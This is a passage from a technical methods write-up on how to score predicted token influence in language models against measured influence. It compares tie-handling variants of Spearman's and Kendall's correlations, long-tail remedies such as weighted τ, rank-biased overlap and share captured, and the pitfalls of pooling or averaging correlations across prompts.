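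Kendall's τ has similar variants. S is again the number of pairs that the two scores put in the same order, and O is the number they put in opposite orders. Tₚ is the number of pairs tied only in the prediction, and Tₘ is the number tied only in the measurement.

| Statistic | Formula | Two-level theory |
|---|---|---|
| τ-a | (S − O) / (n(n − 1)/2) | 15/28 = 0.54 |
| τ-b | (S − O) / √((S + O + Tₚ)(S + O + Tₘ)) | 15/√(28 × 15) = 0.73 |
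| Goodman and Kruskal's gamma | (S − O) / (S + O) | 15/15 = 1 |

τ-a keeps every pair in the denominator, so it equals the average τ under random tie-breaking. Gamma ignores tied pairs completely. It would still be 1 if the theory had separated only A from H and left every other pair tied, which a single two-level score can't do but a theory that compares pairs directly can.

All of these values except gamma depend on the sizes of the groups as well as on whether the theory is right. With 100 tokens, a theory that correctly separates the top half from the bottom half has a ρ of 0.87. A theory that correctly separates the top three from the rest has a ρ of only 0.30, although finding those three may be much more useful.

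### Ties in both scores

Ties that occur in both scores can give a poor theory a high ρ. In the sliding-window example, a theory that orders the 7 tokens within reach at random still has an average ρ of 0.94, because the predicted and measured influences of the other 13 tokens are all zero.

Ecologists have the same problem when they correlate the abundances of microbes across sites, since most microbes are absent from most sites. *Using null models to infer microbial co-occurrence networks* reports that the shared zeros inflate ρ, and recommends breaking ties by adding random noise too small to reorder different values. Averaging ρ over many repetitions gives ρ-a.

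For the sliding window, however, breaking the ties only lowers the average from 0.94 to 0.68. The average stays above 0 because the theory ranks the reachable tokens above the unreachable ones, which anyone could do from the model's window size. If the analyst leaves out the unreachable tokens, the average is 0, as it should be for a random order.

### Sorting errors

Programmers often rank tokens by sorting them and numbering them in order, typically with two calls to `argsort` in Python. This works when there are no ties, but it gives tied tokens different ranks, usually according to their order in the list.

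For the two-level theory, ρ can range from 0.43 to 1.00 on the same data, depending on the order of the tied tokens. If the list runs from A to H, sorting from the highest score to the lowest leaves every token in its correct place, so ρ = 1.00. Sorting from lowest to highest reverses the order within both groups, which gives ρ = 0.43.

In token attribution, tokens are listed in text order, so breaking ties by list order can create false agreement with a position effect. Suppose a theory gives every token the same score, and measured influence rises steadily towards the end of the prompt. Ranking both sets of scores from lowest to highest gives the last token the highest rank in both, so ρ = 1. Ranking them from highest to lowest gives ρ = −1. Both values are wrong, because the correlation is undefined when every predicted score is the same.

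A theory that predicts equal influence for all the middle positions is nearly as vulnerable. If it predicts high influence at the first and last of 256 positions and ties the other 254, the tied positions account for about 98% of the variation in rank, so the sorting routine determines almost all of ρ. When both scores contain the same ties, the error also treats the tied tokens' ranks as matching perfectly.

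A simple check is to reverse the token order in both sets of scores and recompute ρ, which should stay the same if it was computed correctly.

Standard correlation functions avoid this error by giving tied values their average rank. In an example from the documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, the lists 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, 6, 7, 8, 7 have a correlation of 0.82. Breaking the tie between the two 7s by list order would give 0.9 or 0.7, depending on the sort direction. The rank functions in R and in pandas, a Python library for tables, also average tied ranks by default. The error is mainly a risk in hand-written code, which researchers often use to process many prompts at once on a GPU.

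Statistical software usually computes Kendall's τ as τ-b by default. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* that Matlab's function computes τ-b, and the standard functions in R and Python do the same. A paper that reports "Kendall's τ" without further detail therefore probably used τ-b.

### Whether a predicted tie deserves credit

A theory W ranks the eight tokens in the order A, B, C, E, G, F, D, H. It separates the two groups as the two-level theory does, and it correctly orders 9 of the 13 pairs that the two-level theory leaves tied. Random guessing would get 6.5 right on average, so W adds some information.

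| Statistic | Two-level theory | W |
|---|---|---|
| ρ with average ranks | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| τ-b | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Gamma | 1 | 0.71 |
| ρ-a | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| τ-a | 0.54 | 0.71 |

The first three statistics favour the theory that makes fewer distinctions. Nili and colleagues found this problem in neuroscience, where researchers record the brain's responses to many images, measure how much the responses to each pair differ, and test how well a model predicts the ranking of these differences. A detailed model predicts a different value for each pair, but a categorical model may predict only two values, one for images in the same category and one for images in different categories.

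Nili and colleagues simulated responses to 92 images in 12 subjects, so they knew which model was true. Two categorical models scored significantly higher than the true model with Spearman's ρ, but the true model scored significantly higher than every other candidate with τ-a. They recommend τ-a whenever some models predict ties and others make more detailed predictions.

Schütt and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, agree that ordinary ρ, τ-b and τ-c (another variant that adjusts for ties) all favour predictions with ties. They prefer ρ-a to τ-a because it is faster to compute and lets them directly calculate the highest average score any model could reach on noisy data.

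The argument for both statistics is that a theory should score the same, on average, whether it leaves tokens tied or guesses their order at random. A theory then can't raise its score by dropping its weakest predictions, and any extra ordering that is better than chance raises it. Simple theories can still do well under this rule. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* used τ-a to compare models' predictions with people's judgments of how similar objects are, and the neural networks didn't beat the categorical models.

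Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, argue by contrast that a tie can be a correct prediction. They study metrics that score machine translations. Researchers test these metrics against expert translators' ratings, which often tie because many translations have no errors. In the English–German data, 53% of the pairs compared were tied. A metric that gives two flawless translations the same score is right, but no standard version of τ counts this tie as a correct prediction.

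Their example has six translations with human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which is wrong about a single pair out of 15. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which invents an order for six tied pairs. τ-a prefers the second metric, by 0.60 to 0.47, and τ-b barely separates them. Deutsch and colleagues propose pairwise accuracy instead:

accuracy = (S + Tₚₘ) / (n(n − 1)/2)

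where Tₚₘ is the number of pairs tied in both scores. The first metric then scores 0.93 and the second 0.60.

This doesn't transfer directly to tokens, because measured influences are rarely exactly equal. Without measured ties, every predicted tie counts as an error, so the two-level theory has an accuracy of only 0.54, compared with 0.86 for W. Breaking the two-level theory's ties at random would raise its expected accuracy to 0.77, even though this only adds noise to its predictions.

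The results change if the analyst treats small measured differences as ties. In the eight-token data, the measured values for D to H all lie within 0.03 of one another. If repeated measurements typically differ by that much, the data can't show that D has more influence than H. Counting differences below 0.03 as ties raises the two-level theory's accuracy to 0.89 and lowers W's to 0.64. W still has the higher τ-a, 0.64 to 0.54, because the ten ties that the theory got right add nothing to τ-a.

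The choice of measure depends on what the theory implies about the tied tokens. If it implies nothing about their order, τ-a or ρ-a is appropriate. If it predicts that they have equal influence, accuracy with a tolerance tests that prediction. The analyst should set the tolerance from repeated measurements before comparing the theories.

Accuracy also needs a baseline. In the English–German comparison, a metric that gave every translation the same score had an accuracy of 0.534, while the best real metric had 0.605. Detailed theories also need a tolerance, since they almost never predict exact ties. Deutsch and colleagues choose the tolerance that maximises each metric's accuracy on the test data. This treats all the metrics alike, but it means each reported accuracy is a best case. The chosen tolerance also did not carry over well between two years of Chinese–English data with different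 shares of ties.

### Ties at the edge of the top k

Ties can affect top-k overlap only if they cross the boundary of the list. The two-level theory has an overlap of 1 at k = 3, where the boundary falls between its two groups. At k = 5, its list must include two of the five tied tokens D to H. The overlap is 1 if the software picks D and E, but 0.6 if it picks two of F, G and H.

The analyst can report the expected overlap under random tie-breaking:

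expected overlap = (c + (k − a) × b/t) / k

Here a is the number of tokens ranked above the tie, and c is how many of them are in the measured top k. The tie contains t tokens, of which b are in the measured top k. If k = 5, a = 3, c = 3, t = 5 and b = 2, the expected overlap is (3 + 2 × 2/5)/5 = 0.76. The formula assumes that the measured scores have no tie at the top-k boundary.

Including all the tied tokens is a poor alternative here, because the list would then contain the whole prompt and therefore every influential token. Choosing k to match the theory's groups avoids the tie but gives the theory its most favourable cut-off. The expected overlap allows a fair comparison at a k chosen in advance.

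### Constant scores and missing correlations

If all the tokens in a prompt have the same predicted score, or all have the same measured score, ρ and τ-b are undefined because those ranks have no spread and both formulas divide zero by zero. SciPy gives a warning and returns "not a number", a placeholder for a missing value. Pandas skips such values by default when it averages, so the prompt can be left out of the result unnoticed.

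Averaging only over prompts where ρ is defined can reverse a comparison between two theories. Suppose one theory has a ρ of 0.6 on each of 60 prompts and gives constant scores on 40 harder ones, which leaves ρ undefined there. A rival has a ρ of 0.7 on each of the first 60 and 0.2 on each of the other 40. The first theory then averages 0.60 and the rival 0.50, although the rival did better on all 60 prompts where both correlations exist.

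Deutsch and colleagues found that a metric's mean τ-b can rise when sentences with constant scores drop out of the average. MaTESe, which often predicts ties, had a mean τ-b of 0.281, ahead of 0.270 for Metric-X, which predicts few. But MaTESe's average covered only 773 source sentences, compared with 1,133 for Metric-X. On the same 773, Metric-X scored 0.296, higher than MaTESe. They also showed that rounding Metric-X's scores into a few coarse levels raised its average by a large margin, because the scores for difficult sentences became constant and those sentences dropped out.

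τ-a and ρ-a avoid the problem, since their denominators don't depend on the ties and a constant prediction scores 0. Analysts who use ordinary ρ or τ-b can also enter 0 for these prompts. Deutsch and colleagues object that this penalises a metric for predicting ties even when the human scores are tied too.

For tokens, treating the two cases separately mostly resolves the objection. When the measured influence is constant, the prompt can't test any theory's ranking, so it should be excluded for every theory. When only the prediction is constant, the theory has failed to rank tokens that do differ, and a score of 0 is fair. Papers should report how many prompts fall into each case, because a large number with constant measured influence may mean the measurement is too coarse.

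## Long-tailed scores

In many prompts, a few tokens have most of the measured influence and the rest have almost none. Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ count a mistake equally wherever it occurs in the ranking, so the order of the many negligible tokens can determine most of the result.

### Five influential tokens out of 100

Suppose five of a prompt's 100 tokens have 90% of the measured influence. A "head theory" ranks the five correctly above the rest and orders the other 95 at random. A "tail theory" orders the 95 correctly but places the five at random in the ranking.

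| Expected value | Head theory | Tail theory |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Top-5 overlap | 1 | 0.05 |

The 100 tokens form 4,950 pairs, and 4,465 of these contain no influential token. The head theory does no better than chance on those 4,465 pairs and orders the other 485 correctly, so its expected τ is 485/4,950, or about 0.10.

*A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) compares two rankings of about four million Wikipedia pages, one by number of incoming links and the other by PageRank, which also considers the importance of the linking pages. The two top-20 lists share 18 pages, but τ between the full rankings is only 0.75. Among pages with one or two incoming links, τ is 0.31, so much of the disagreement comes from obscure pages.

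### Dropping or tying negligible tokens

The simplest remedy is to choose a noise threshold, such as the typical difference between two repeated measurements, and compute ρ only on tokens whose measured influence exceeds it. This assumes the order of the remaining tokens is reliable. In the 100-token example, only the five influential tokens remain, and the head theory's ρ rises to 1.

But dropping tokens hides false alarms. A theory that ranked 50 negligible tokens above all five influential ones would still have a ρ of 1 if it put those five in the right order. The result also depends heavily on the threshold. On the eight-token data, Q's ρ is 0.86 with all the tokens, 0.40 with a threshold of 0.025 and −0.50 with a threshold of 0.05. Dropping tokens may also leave so few that ρ could be high or low by chance. Across random orders of five tokens, ρ has a standard deviation of 0.5.

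It is better to keep every token and treat those below the threshold as tied in the measurement. Somers' D then counts only the pairs that the measurement can order:

D = (S − O) / (number of pairs with different measured values)

S and O are again the numbers of pairs in the same and opposite orders. Pairs that only the theory ties stay in the denominator, so leaving tokens unranked can't raise a theory's score. The head theory scores 1, the tail theory has an expected score of 0, and the theory with 50 false alarms scores −0.03.

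A single threshold still treats a token just below it as negligible and one just above it as fully distinct. In *When Rank Order Isn't Enough*, Kutlu, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) address a similar problem in search engine evaluation by proposing two rank correlations that consider whether the difference between two scores is statistically significant. One of them also gives more weight to the top of the ranking. Applying this approach to tokens would require enough repeated measurements to test each difference.

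### Weighted Kendall's τ

Vigna keeps all the pairs but gives more weight to those that contain a highly ranked item. Without ties,

weighted τ = (weight of pairs in the same order − weight of pairs in opposite orders) / total weight

weight of tokens i and j = 1/rᵢ + 1/rⱼ

where r is a token's rank, starting from 1 for the most influential. On the Wikipedia data this raises the agreement between incoming links and PageRank from 0.75 to 0.95. It also lowers the agreement between two other measures of importance, harmonic centrality and closeness, from 0.92 to 0.28. Their top-20 lists have no pages in common, so the lower value is more informative.

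The analyst has to choose whether measured or predicted ranks set the weights. With measured ranks, P scores 0.63 and Q scores 0.57, because Q's three errors all involve A, the most influential token. With predicted ranks, Q scores 0.73, because Q ranks A fourth and errors involving A therefore count for less. Vigna averages the two scores when neither ranking is the reference, which gives Q 0.65 and puts it ahead of P. In a test of predicted influence, the measurement is the reference, so measured ranks are the better choice.

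By default, SciPy's `weightedtau` function averages two results, one weighted by the predicted ranks and one by the measured ranks. Setting `rank=None` and passing the measured scores first makes it weight by the measured ranks only. The function gives the most weight to the highest values, so passing ranks in which 1 means most influential, instead of scores, would give the most weight to the least influential tokens.

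Weights of 1/r may also fall too slowly. In the 100-token example, pairs of negligible tokens still have 53% of the total weight, and the tail theory scores 0.52 to the head theory's 0.47. With weights of 1/r², the tail theory scores 0.10 and the head theory 0.90. Vigna advises against such steep weights for large graphs. On Wikipedia, they raised the agreement among all the measures except closeness to about 1.00, while logarithmic weights barely changed τ. The correct steepness depends on how quickly measured influence falls, so no weighting function is right for every prompt. Analysts should therefore choose the function before comparing theories.

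### Average-precision τ

Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, avoid choosing a weighting function. Their statistic goes down the predicted ranking and checks each token against those above it:

average-precision τ = (2/(n − 1)) × Σ C(i)/(i − 1) − 1, summed from i = 2 to n

C(i) is the number of tokens above predicted rank i that actually have more influence than the token at rank i. The statistic is the probability, rescaled like τ, that two tokens are in the correct order when one picks a token at random from all but the top-ranked one, then picks another at random from those above it.

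Yilmaz and colleagues give two rankings of eight items, 4 3 1 2 5 6 7 8 and 1 2 3 4 8 7 5 6. Both have a τ of 0.64, but average-precision τ is 0.24 for the first, which has its errors in the top half, and 0.77 for the second, which has them in the bottom half. They also prove that the two statistics are equal in expectation if errors are spread evenly through the ranking. An average-precision τ well below τ therefore suggests that errors are concentrated near the top.

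This statistic gives the top ranks too little weight when scores have a long tail. Every predicted rank after the first has equal weight in the sum, and in the 100-token example, 95 of those 99 ranks belong to the tail. The tail theory still has an expected score of 0.90, compared with only 0.20 for the head theory.

The score also depends on which ranking supplies the order. An analyst who follows the formula gets 0.71 for Q and 0.51 for P. Swapping the two rankings by mistake lowers Q's score to 0.48 and leaves P's at 0.51.

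### Rank-biased overlap

Rank-biased overlap, which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) introduced in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, averages top-k overlap over every depth:

rank-biased overlap = (1 − p)(A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

A₁ is the top-1 overlap, A₂ the top-2 overlap and so on. When both rankings contain the same n tokens, the overlap is 1 from depth n onwards. The persistence parameter p is the probability that a reader going down both lists continues from one depth to the next. On average, the reader stops at depth 1/(1 − p), which is 10 for p = 0.9 and 50 for p = 0.98.

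Changing p can reverse a comparison:

| Expected rank-biased overlap, 100 tokens | p = 0.9 | p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Head theory | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Tail theory | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Random order | 0.10 | 0.43 |

The chance level also depends on the length of the prompt. For a random order it is (1 − pⁿ)/(n(1 − p)), so with p = 0.9 it is 0.71 for eight tokens. Q's score of 0.83 on the eight-token data is therefore only 0.12 above chance. P still scores higher, at 0.93. Analysts should set p from the number of tokens they expect to matter and report the chance level.

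Some programs stop the sum at a fixed depth. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), which uses the statistic to compare AI search results, notes that the truncated sum is a lower bound, since any overlap further down the rankings could only increase the sum. Full token rankings are normally available, so truncation is unnecessary.

*The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) shows that ordering tied documents by ID inflates the rank-biased overlap score, just as breaking ties by text order can inflate ρ. One of the paper's formulas averages the score over all ways of breaking the ties, as ρ-a and τ-a do.

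### The share of influence captured

All the statistics so far use ranks to decide which tokens matter. The measured scores show this directly:

share captured = measured influence of the predicted top k / measured influence of all tokens

With k = 5, the head theory captures 90% of the influence and the tail theory about 5%. On the eight-token data with k = 3, P captures 88% and Q captures 32%. The best possible share is also 88%, so dividing by it gives P a score of 1 and Q a score of 0.36. Before this division, a random list captures k/n of the influence on average.

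This measure makes sense only if the sizes of the measured effects are meaningful and can be added. The same tokens can have different shares of the total depending on whether effects are measured on a logit margin or a log-probability. Replacement can miss redundant tokens, so a list that contains both copies of a repeated fact may appear to capture almost no influence. The scores also have to be nonnegative, which means using absolute effects. If one token has 90% of the influence, any list that includes it scores at least 0.90, regardless of which other tokens it contains.

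Search researchers use a related measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain, which doesn't require choosing k. It divides each item's value by a logarithm of its predicted rank, adds the results, and divides the sum by the total for the ideal order. *Learning to Rank Scientific Documents from the Crowd* (2016) applies it to relevance judgments. P scores 0.995 and Q scores 0.69 when the value is measured influence and the divisor is log₂(rank + 1).

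The next table compares the main remedies. Somers' D uses a threshold of 0.05 for P and Q, and the share captured uses k = 3 for P and Q and k = 5 for the other two theories.

| Statistic | P | Q | Head theory | Tail theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Somers' D with a threshold | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted τ, measured ranks | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
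| Average-precision τ | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Share captured | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

### Pearson correlation on raw scores and logarithms

Pearson's correlation, r, applies the formula for ρ to the scores instead of their ranks. It tests whether predicted and measured influence are linearly related, and tokens with scores far from the average affect it most.

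P and Q only rank the tokens, but r requires scores. One way to get them is to assign the measured values to the tokens in each theory's order. Q then gives 0.60 to B, 0.20 to C, 0.08 to D and 0.04 to A. With these scores, r is 0.997 for P and 0.14 for Q, whereas ρ is higher for Q (0.86) than for P (0.52). Token A accounts for 79% of the variation in measured influence, so r depends mainly on how accurately a theory scores A.

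A single extreme token can therefore produce a high correlation by itself. Language models often direct a lot of attention to the first token of a prompt, whatever it is, so a prediction based on attention may give it an extreme score. Suppose the first token lies D standard deviations above the mean of the others in both sets of scores, and the remaining scores are unrelated. Then

r = D² / (n + D²)

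With 100 tokens and D = 30, r is 0.90, but the expected ρ is 0.03. r can also be misleadingly low. If the first token has an extreme predicted score but average measured influence, and the scores for all the other tokens agree perfectly, r is 0.32 while ρ is about 0.99. Analysts who report r should recompute it without the first token, and without the most influential token if that is a different one.

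Taking logarithms of the scores before computing r reduces the effect of extreme values. It also means that r measures how well a power law, rather than a straight line, describes the relation between predicted and measured influence. On log scores, r is 0.86 for P and 0.61 for Q.

Logarithms create a new problem at the bottom of the ranking, where they magnify small differences. Suppose a theory predicts the eight measured values exactly, but a second measurement gives an influence of 0.000001 for H instead of 0.012. On raw scores r stays above 0.999, but on log scores it drops from 1 to 0.68. Zeros and negative effects have no logarithm. Adding a small constant to every score solves the problem with zeros, but then the result depends on the constant.

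### Two studies that preferred Pearson's correlation

*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) argues that Pearson's r is better than Kendall's τ for comparing attribution methods. In its made-up example, two methods score the words of "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One gives "great" a score of 1.00 and the other gives it 0.80. Both score the other six words between 0.01 and 0.06, but in opposite orders. As a result, τ is −0.43 even though the methods agree on the decisive word, while r is 0.99.

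They then compared four attribution methods on two kinds of model, a recurrent network with attention and DistilBERT, over four text classification datasets. Averaged over pairs of methods, the results were:

| Dataset | Recurrent network, τ | Recurrent network, r | DistilBERT, τ | DistilBERT, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Movie-review sentences | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
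| Question types | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Full movie reviews | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Jukić and colleagues take the consistently higher r as a sign that τ harshly penalises small differences between tokens of similar importance. But τ is normally lower than r even without a long tail. For normally distributed scores, an r of 0.66 corresponds to a τ of 0.46, and they found a higher τ of 0.52. For DistilBERT, the τ values are only 0.02 to 0.05 below those predicted by the same conversion. These averages are therefore weak evidence that noise in the tail lowered τ, although the made-up example shows that it can.

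Another of their results shows more clearly that the choice between τ and r matters. They retrained the models with a penalty that makes the internal vectors for different words less alike, hoping that attribution methods would agree more. For the recurrent network on full movie reviews, this raised τ from 0.47 to 0.52 but lowered r from 0.72 to 0.64. They acknowledge that they have no true token importances, which could settle whether the penalty helped.

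Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, found a larger gap with a different kind of data. They trained transformers on sentences generated from a grammar. A small neural network then used a transformer's internal vectors to predict how probable it was that each span of words formed a grammatical phrase. For a transformer with 12 layers, the predictions agreed with the correct probabilities as follows:

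| Span length | Spearman's ρ | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 5 words | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 10 words | 0.43 | 0.78 |

Most long spans are very unlikely to be phrases, so their correct probabilities are close to zero and their exact order is hard to predict. Zhao and colleagues prefer r because it mainly reflects the spans with high probabilities. The choice of measure also affects which model looks best. For spans of 10 words, a three-layer transformer had a higher ρ than the 12-layer one (0.59 against 0.43) but a lower r (0.73 against 0.78).

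ρ and r can also agree closely. *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) compared how long people looked at each word with several predictions, including attention flow, a method related to rollout, and reported little difference between the two statistics. The reading times were spread fairly evenly over the words, with an average entropy of about 3.4 bits, compared with 4.09 for a uniform spread.

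Entropy gives a quick check for a long tail. If m is each token's share of the measured influence, the effective number of tokens is 2^H, where H = −Σ m log₂ m. This is about 11 out of 17 for the reading times and 3.6 out of 8 for the eight-token data. The choice of statistic matters more as this number gets smaller relative to the prompt length.

### Why ranks are still useful

The evidence from long-tailed data is a good reason to supplement ρ and τ, but r isn't a general replacement for them, because many predictions imply only an order. Suppose a theory ranks all eight tokens correctly and gives them evenly spaced scores from 8 down to 1. Its r is 0.75, well below P's 0.997, even though P misorders ten pairs. The value is low only because of the spacing of the scores, which the theory may not predict.

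Even when a theory predicts the size of each token's influence, as rollout does if its shares are read literally, a high Pearson's r on a long-tailed prompt may depend on one or two tokens. In that case, r is weak evidence that the theory explains why the other tokens differ in influence.

For most token-level tests, the share of influence captured is the best supplement to ρ or τ, because it uses the measured sizes without requiring the theory to predict them. Somers' D with a noise threshold is a good alternative when the order of the influential tokens also matters. In the 100-token example, a ρ of 0.14 together with a share of 0.90 would show that the head theory correctly predicts which tokens are influential and fails only on the rest.

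## Averaging over prompts before or after correlating

Most tests cover hundreds of prompts, so the analyst has to combine them into one result. There are three common procedures:

- compute ρ over the tokens of each prompt and average the results (the per-prompt correlation)
- put the tokens of all the prompts in one list and compute ρ once (the pooled correlation)
- average the influence at each position over the prompts, then compute ρ between the predicted and measured position profiles (the profile correlation)

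| Procedure | Items in the ranking | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt | Tokens of one prompt | Does the theory order the tokens of a typical prompt correctly? |
| Pooled | Tokens of all prompts | Do tokens with higher predicted scores have more influence, whichever prompts they come from? |
| Profile | Positions | Does the theory describe how influence depends on position on average? |

The per-prompt correlation suits methods that explain individual outputs. The pooled correlation is useful when scores must be comparable between prompts, such as when a program deletes every token whose predicted score is below a fixed threshold. The profile correlation suits theories of position bias.

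A per-prompt mean should come with some measure of spread, because a mean of 0 could come from a ρ of 0 in every prompt or from a ρ of 1 in half of them and −1 in the rest. (Some analysts average after Fisher's transformation, which stretches values near 1 and −1.)

### A perfect profile from uncorrelated prompts

Suppose a theory predicts that influence falls from position 1 to position 4, and the analyst measures it in two prompts.

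| Position | Predicted rank | Influence in prompt 1 | Influence in prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

In each prompt Σd² = 10, so ρ = 0 and the per-prompt correlation is 0. The predicted and measured averages both fall steadily, so the profile correlation is 1. Pooling the eight tokens gives a correlation of 0.17.

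With only two prompts, the perfect profile could easily be luck. With many prompts, the same pattern appears whenever position has a real effect that is small compared with the effect of the words. Suppose a theory predicts the effect of position exactly, but the words in each prompt add independent variation whose standard deviation is s times as large. With N prompts, the typical Pearson correlations are

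within one prompt: 1/√(1 + s²)

between profiles: 1/√(1 + s²/N)

If s = 10 and N = 1,000, these are 0.10 and 0.95, so a theory can describe position bias almost perfectly and still be of little use for finding the influential words in a particular prompt.

Averaging removes the effects of the text unless they occur at the same position in every prompt. Chowdhury used this to test whether a trained model reacts to breaks between documents. Each of 200 sequences joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, so the breaks fell at the same positions in every sequence and averaging preserved their effects. The trained model's averaged profile had sharp spikes at the breaks, and the profile of an untrained copy had none.

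Profiles also require prompts of equal length, or a rule for aligning them. Herasimchyk and colleagues cut each text to a fixed length and discard shorter ones. Without this step, position 50 might be the last token of one prompt and an early token of another. Aligning the prompts at one end would then blur any peak at the other end.

When the averaging is done also matters for the prediction. Herasimchyk and colleagues state their theory for attention matrices that are averaged over the dataset and then combined across layers by rollout. Computing a rollout for each prompt and then averaging the rollouts can give a different result. For example, suppose a route has two links, with weights of 0.8 and 0.8 in one prompt and 0.2 and 0.2 in another. The average of the two products is 0.34, but the product of the average weights is 0.25, because averaging first loses the fact that both links are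 strong in the same prompt.

### How pooling can reverse the result

In the next example, the theory is completely wrong within each prompt.

| | Predicted influence | Measured influence | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | −1 |
| Prompt 2 | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 14, 13, 12, 11 | −1 |
| Pooled | | | +0.52 |

The pooled correlation is positive because both scores are higher in the second prompt. The eight tokens form 28 pairs, and the theory puts all 12 pairs within a prompt in the wrong order and all 16 pairs between prompts in the right order. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

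The pooled ρ is the sum of +0.76 from differences between prompts and −0.24 from the order of tokens within them. If the theory had ordered the tokens within each prompt at random, the within-prompt contribution would have averaged 0 and the pooled ρ would have averaged 0.76.

Pooling more prompts makes this worse. Suppose N long prompts have equal lengths, and the predicted and measured scores both put the prompts in the same order, with no overlap between them. A theory that orders tokens at random within each prompt then has an expected pooled ρ of about 1 − 1/N², which is 0.99 for ten prompts. Scores from real prompts overlap considerably, but when many prompts are pooled, only a small minority of token pairs come from the same prompt. If Jin and colleagues had pooled the 12 tokens from each of their 64 Wikipedia prompts, only 1.4% of the pairs would have come from the same prompt.

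Pooling can also make a good theory look bad. Suppose the predictions run from 1 to 4 in one prompt and 11 to 14 in another, while the measurements run from 11 to 14 in the first and 1 to 4 in the second. Then ρ is 1 within each prompt but −0.52 when the prompts are pooled. A milder version is likely when comparing rollout with gradient influence. Rollout scores add up to one in every prompt, whereas gradients shrink when the model is confident. Rollout can't predict that difference between prompts, so the pooled correlation may be much lower than the per-prompt one.

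The same problem occurs whenever a ranking mixes different kinds of items. Abbes and colleagues rank a model's layers by how much the model depends on each one and by how much fine-tuning changes it. For Zamba2, which combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, the correlation between the two rankings is only 0.05. They interpret this as the average of two opposite patterns, one for each type of block. But the correlation also reflects the difference between the types. Attention blocks make up 16.7% of the layers and receive 36.3% of the fine-tuning change, but account for only 10.4% of the model's dependence. This difference lowers the overall correlation whatever the order within each type, so separate correlations for the two types would be a better test of their interpretation.

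### Normalising each prompt first

Many analysts divide each token's influence by the total for its prompt, so that every prompt's scores add up to one. This leaves the per-prompt correlation unchanged but can greatly change the other two.

In the example with a pooled ρ of +0.52, the predicted shares range from 0.10 to 0.40 in the first prompt and from 0.22 to 0.28 in the second. The measured shares cover the same ranges in reverse order. Pooling the shares gives ρ = −1, the same as within each prompt.

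When prompts differ in length, however, normalising creates a new difference between them, because the average share is 0.02 in a prompt of 50 tokens and 0.01 in a prompt of 100. If influence is spread evenly enough that every share in the shorter prompt exceeds every share in the longer one, a theory that orders the tokens at random within each prompt has an expected pooled ρ of 0.67. Multiplying each share by the number of tokens in its prompt removes this difference in averages.

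Another option is to rank the tokens within each prompt and pool the ranks. When the prompts have equal lengths and no ties, the Pearson correlation of the pooled ranks equals the mean per-prompt ρ. An analyst who wants to remove all differences between prompts might as well report that mean.

For profiles, normalising changes how much each prompt contributes to the average. In the first example, the total measured influence is 30 in one prompt and 23 in the other.

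| Position | Average influence | Average share | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.32 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 0.27 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.18 | 2.5 |

The profile correlation is 1 when computed from the raw scores and 0.8 when computed from the shares. Within-prompt ranks give a flat profile, so ρ is undefined.

A single prompt with large scores can have a much greater effect. Suppose nine prompts have measured influences of 4, 3, 2 and 1, as the theory predicts, and a tenth has 0, 20, 40 and 60. The average of the raw scores rises from 3.6 to 6.9 across the four tokens, so the profile correlation is −1. If we divide each prompt's scores by their sum before averaging, the average falls from 0.36 to 0.14 and the profile correlation is 1. The mean of the per-prompt correlations is 0.8 with or without this normalisation.

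Raw averages make sense when the total effect over a dataset matters. Shares are better when every prompt should count equally, but they require nonnegative scores. If a prompt's positive and negative effects nearly cancel, dividing by their total produces very large values.

Herasimchyk and colleagues average the raw gradient norms over prompts and then divide the average profile by its total. The division makes the profile comparable with rollout but doesn't equalize the prompts' contributions. Their output f is the probability of the model's most likely token, so confident prompts contribute very little, as they do with log-probabilities. With only two possible answers, the gradient of a probability p is proportional to p(1 − p), and a prompt with p = 0.5 contributes about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.99 if the logit margin is equally sensitive in both. The measured profile may therefore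 mostly describe prompts for which no token has a high probability. Also computing the profile by dividing each prompt's norms by their total before averaging would show whether this matters.

### What the Wasserstein distance adds

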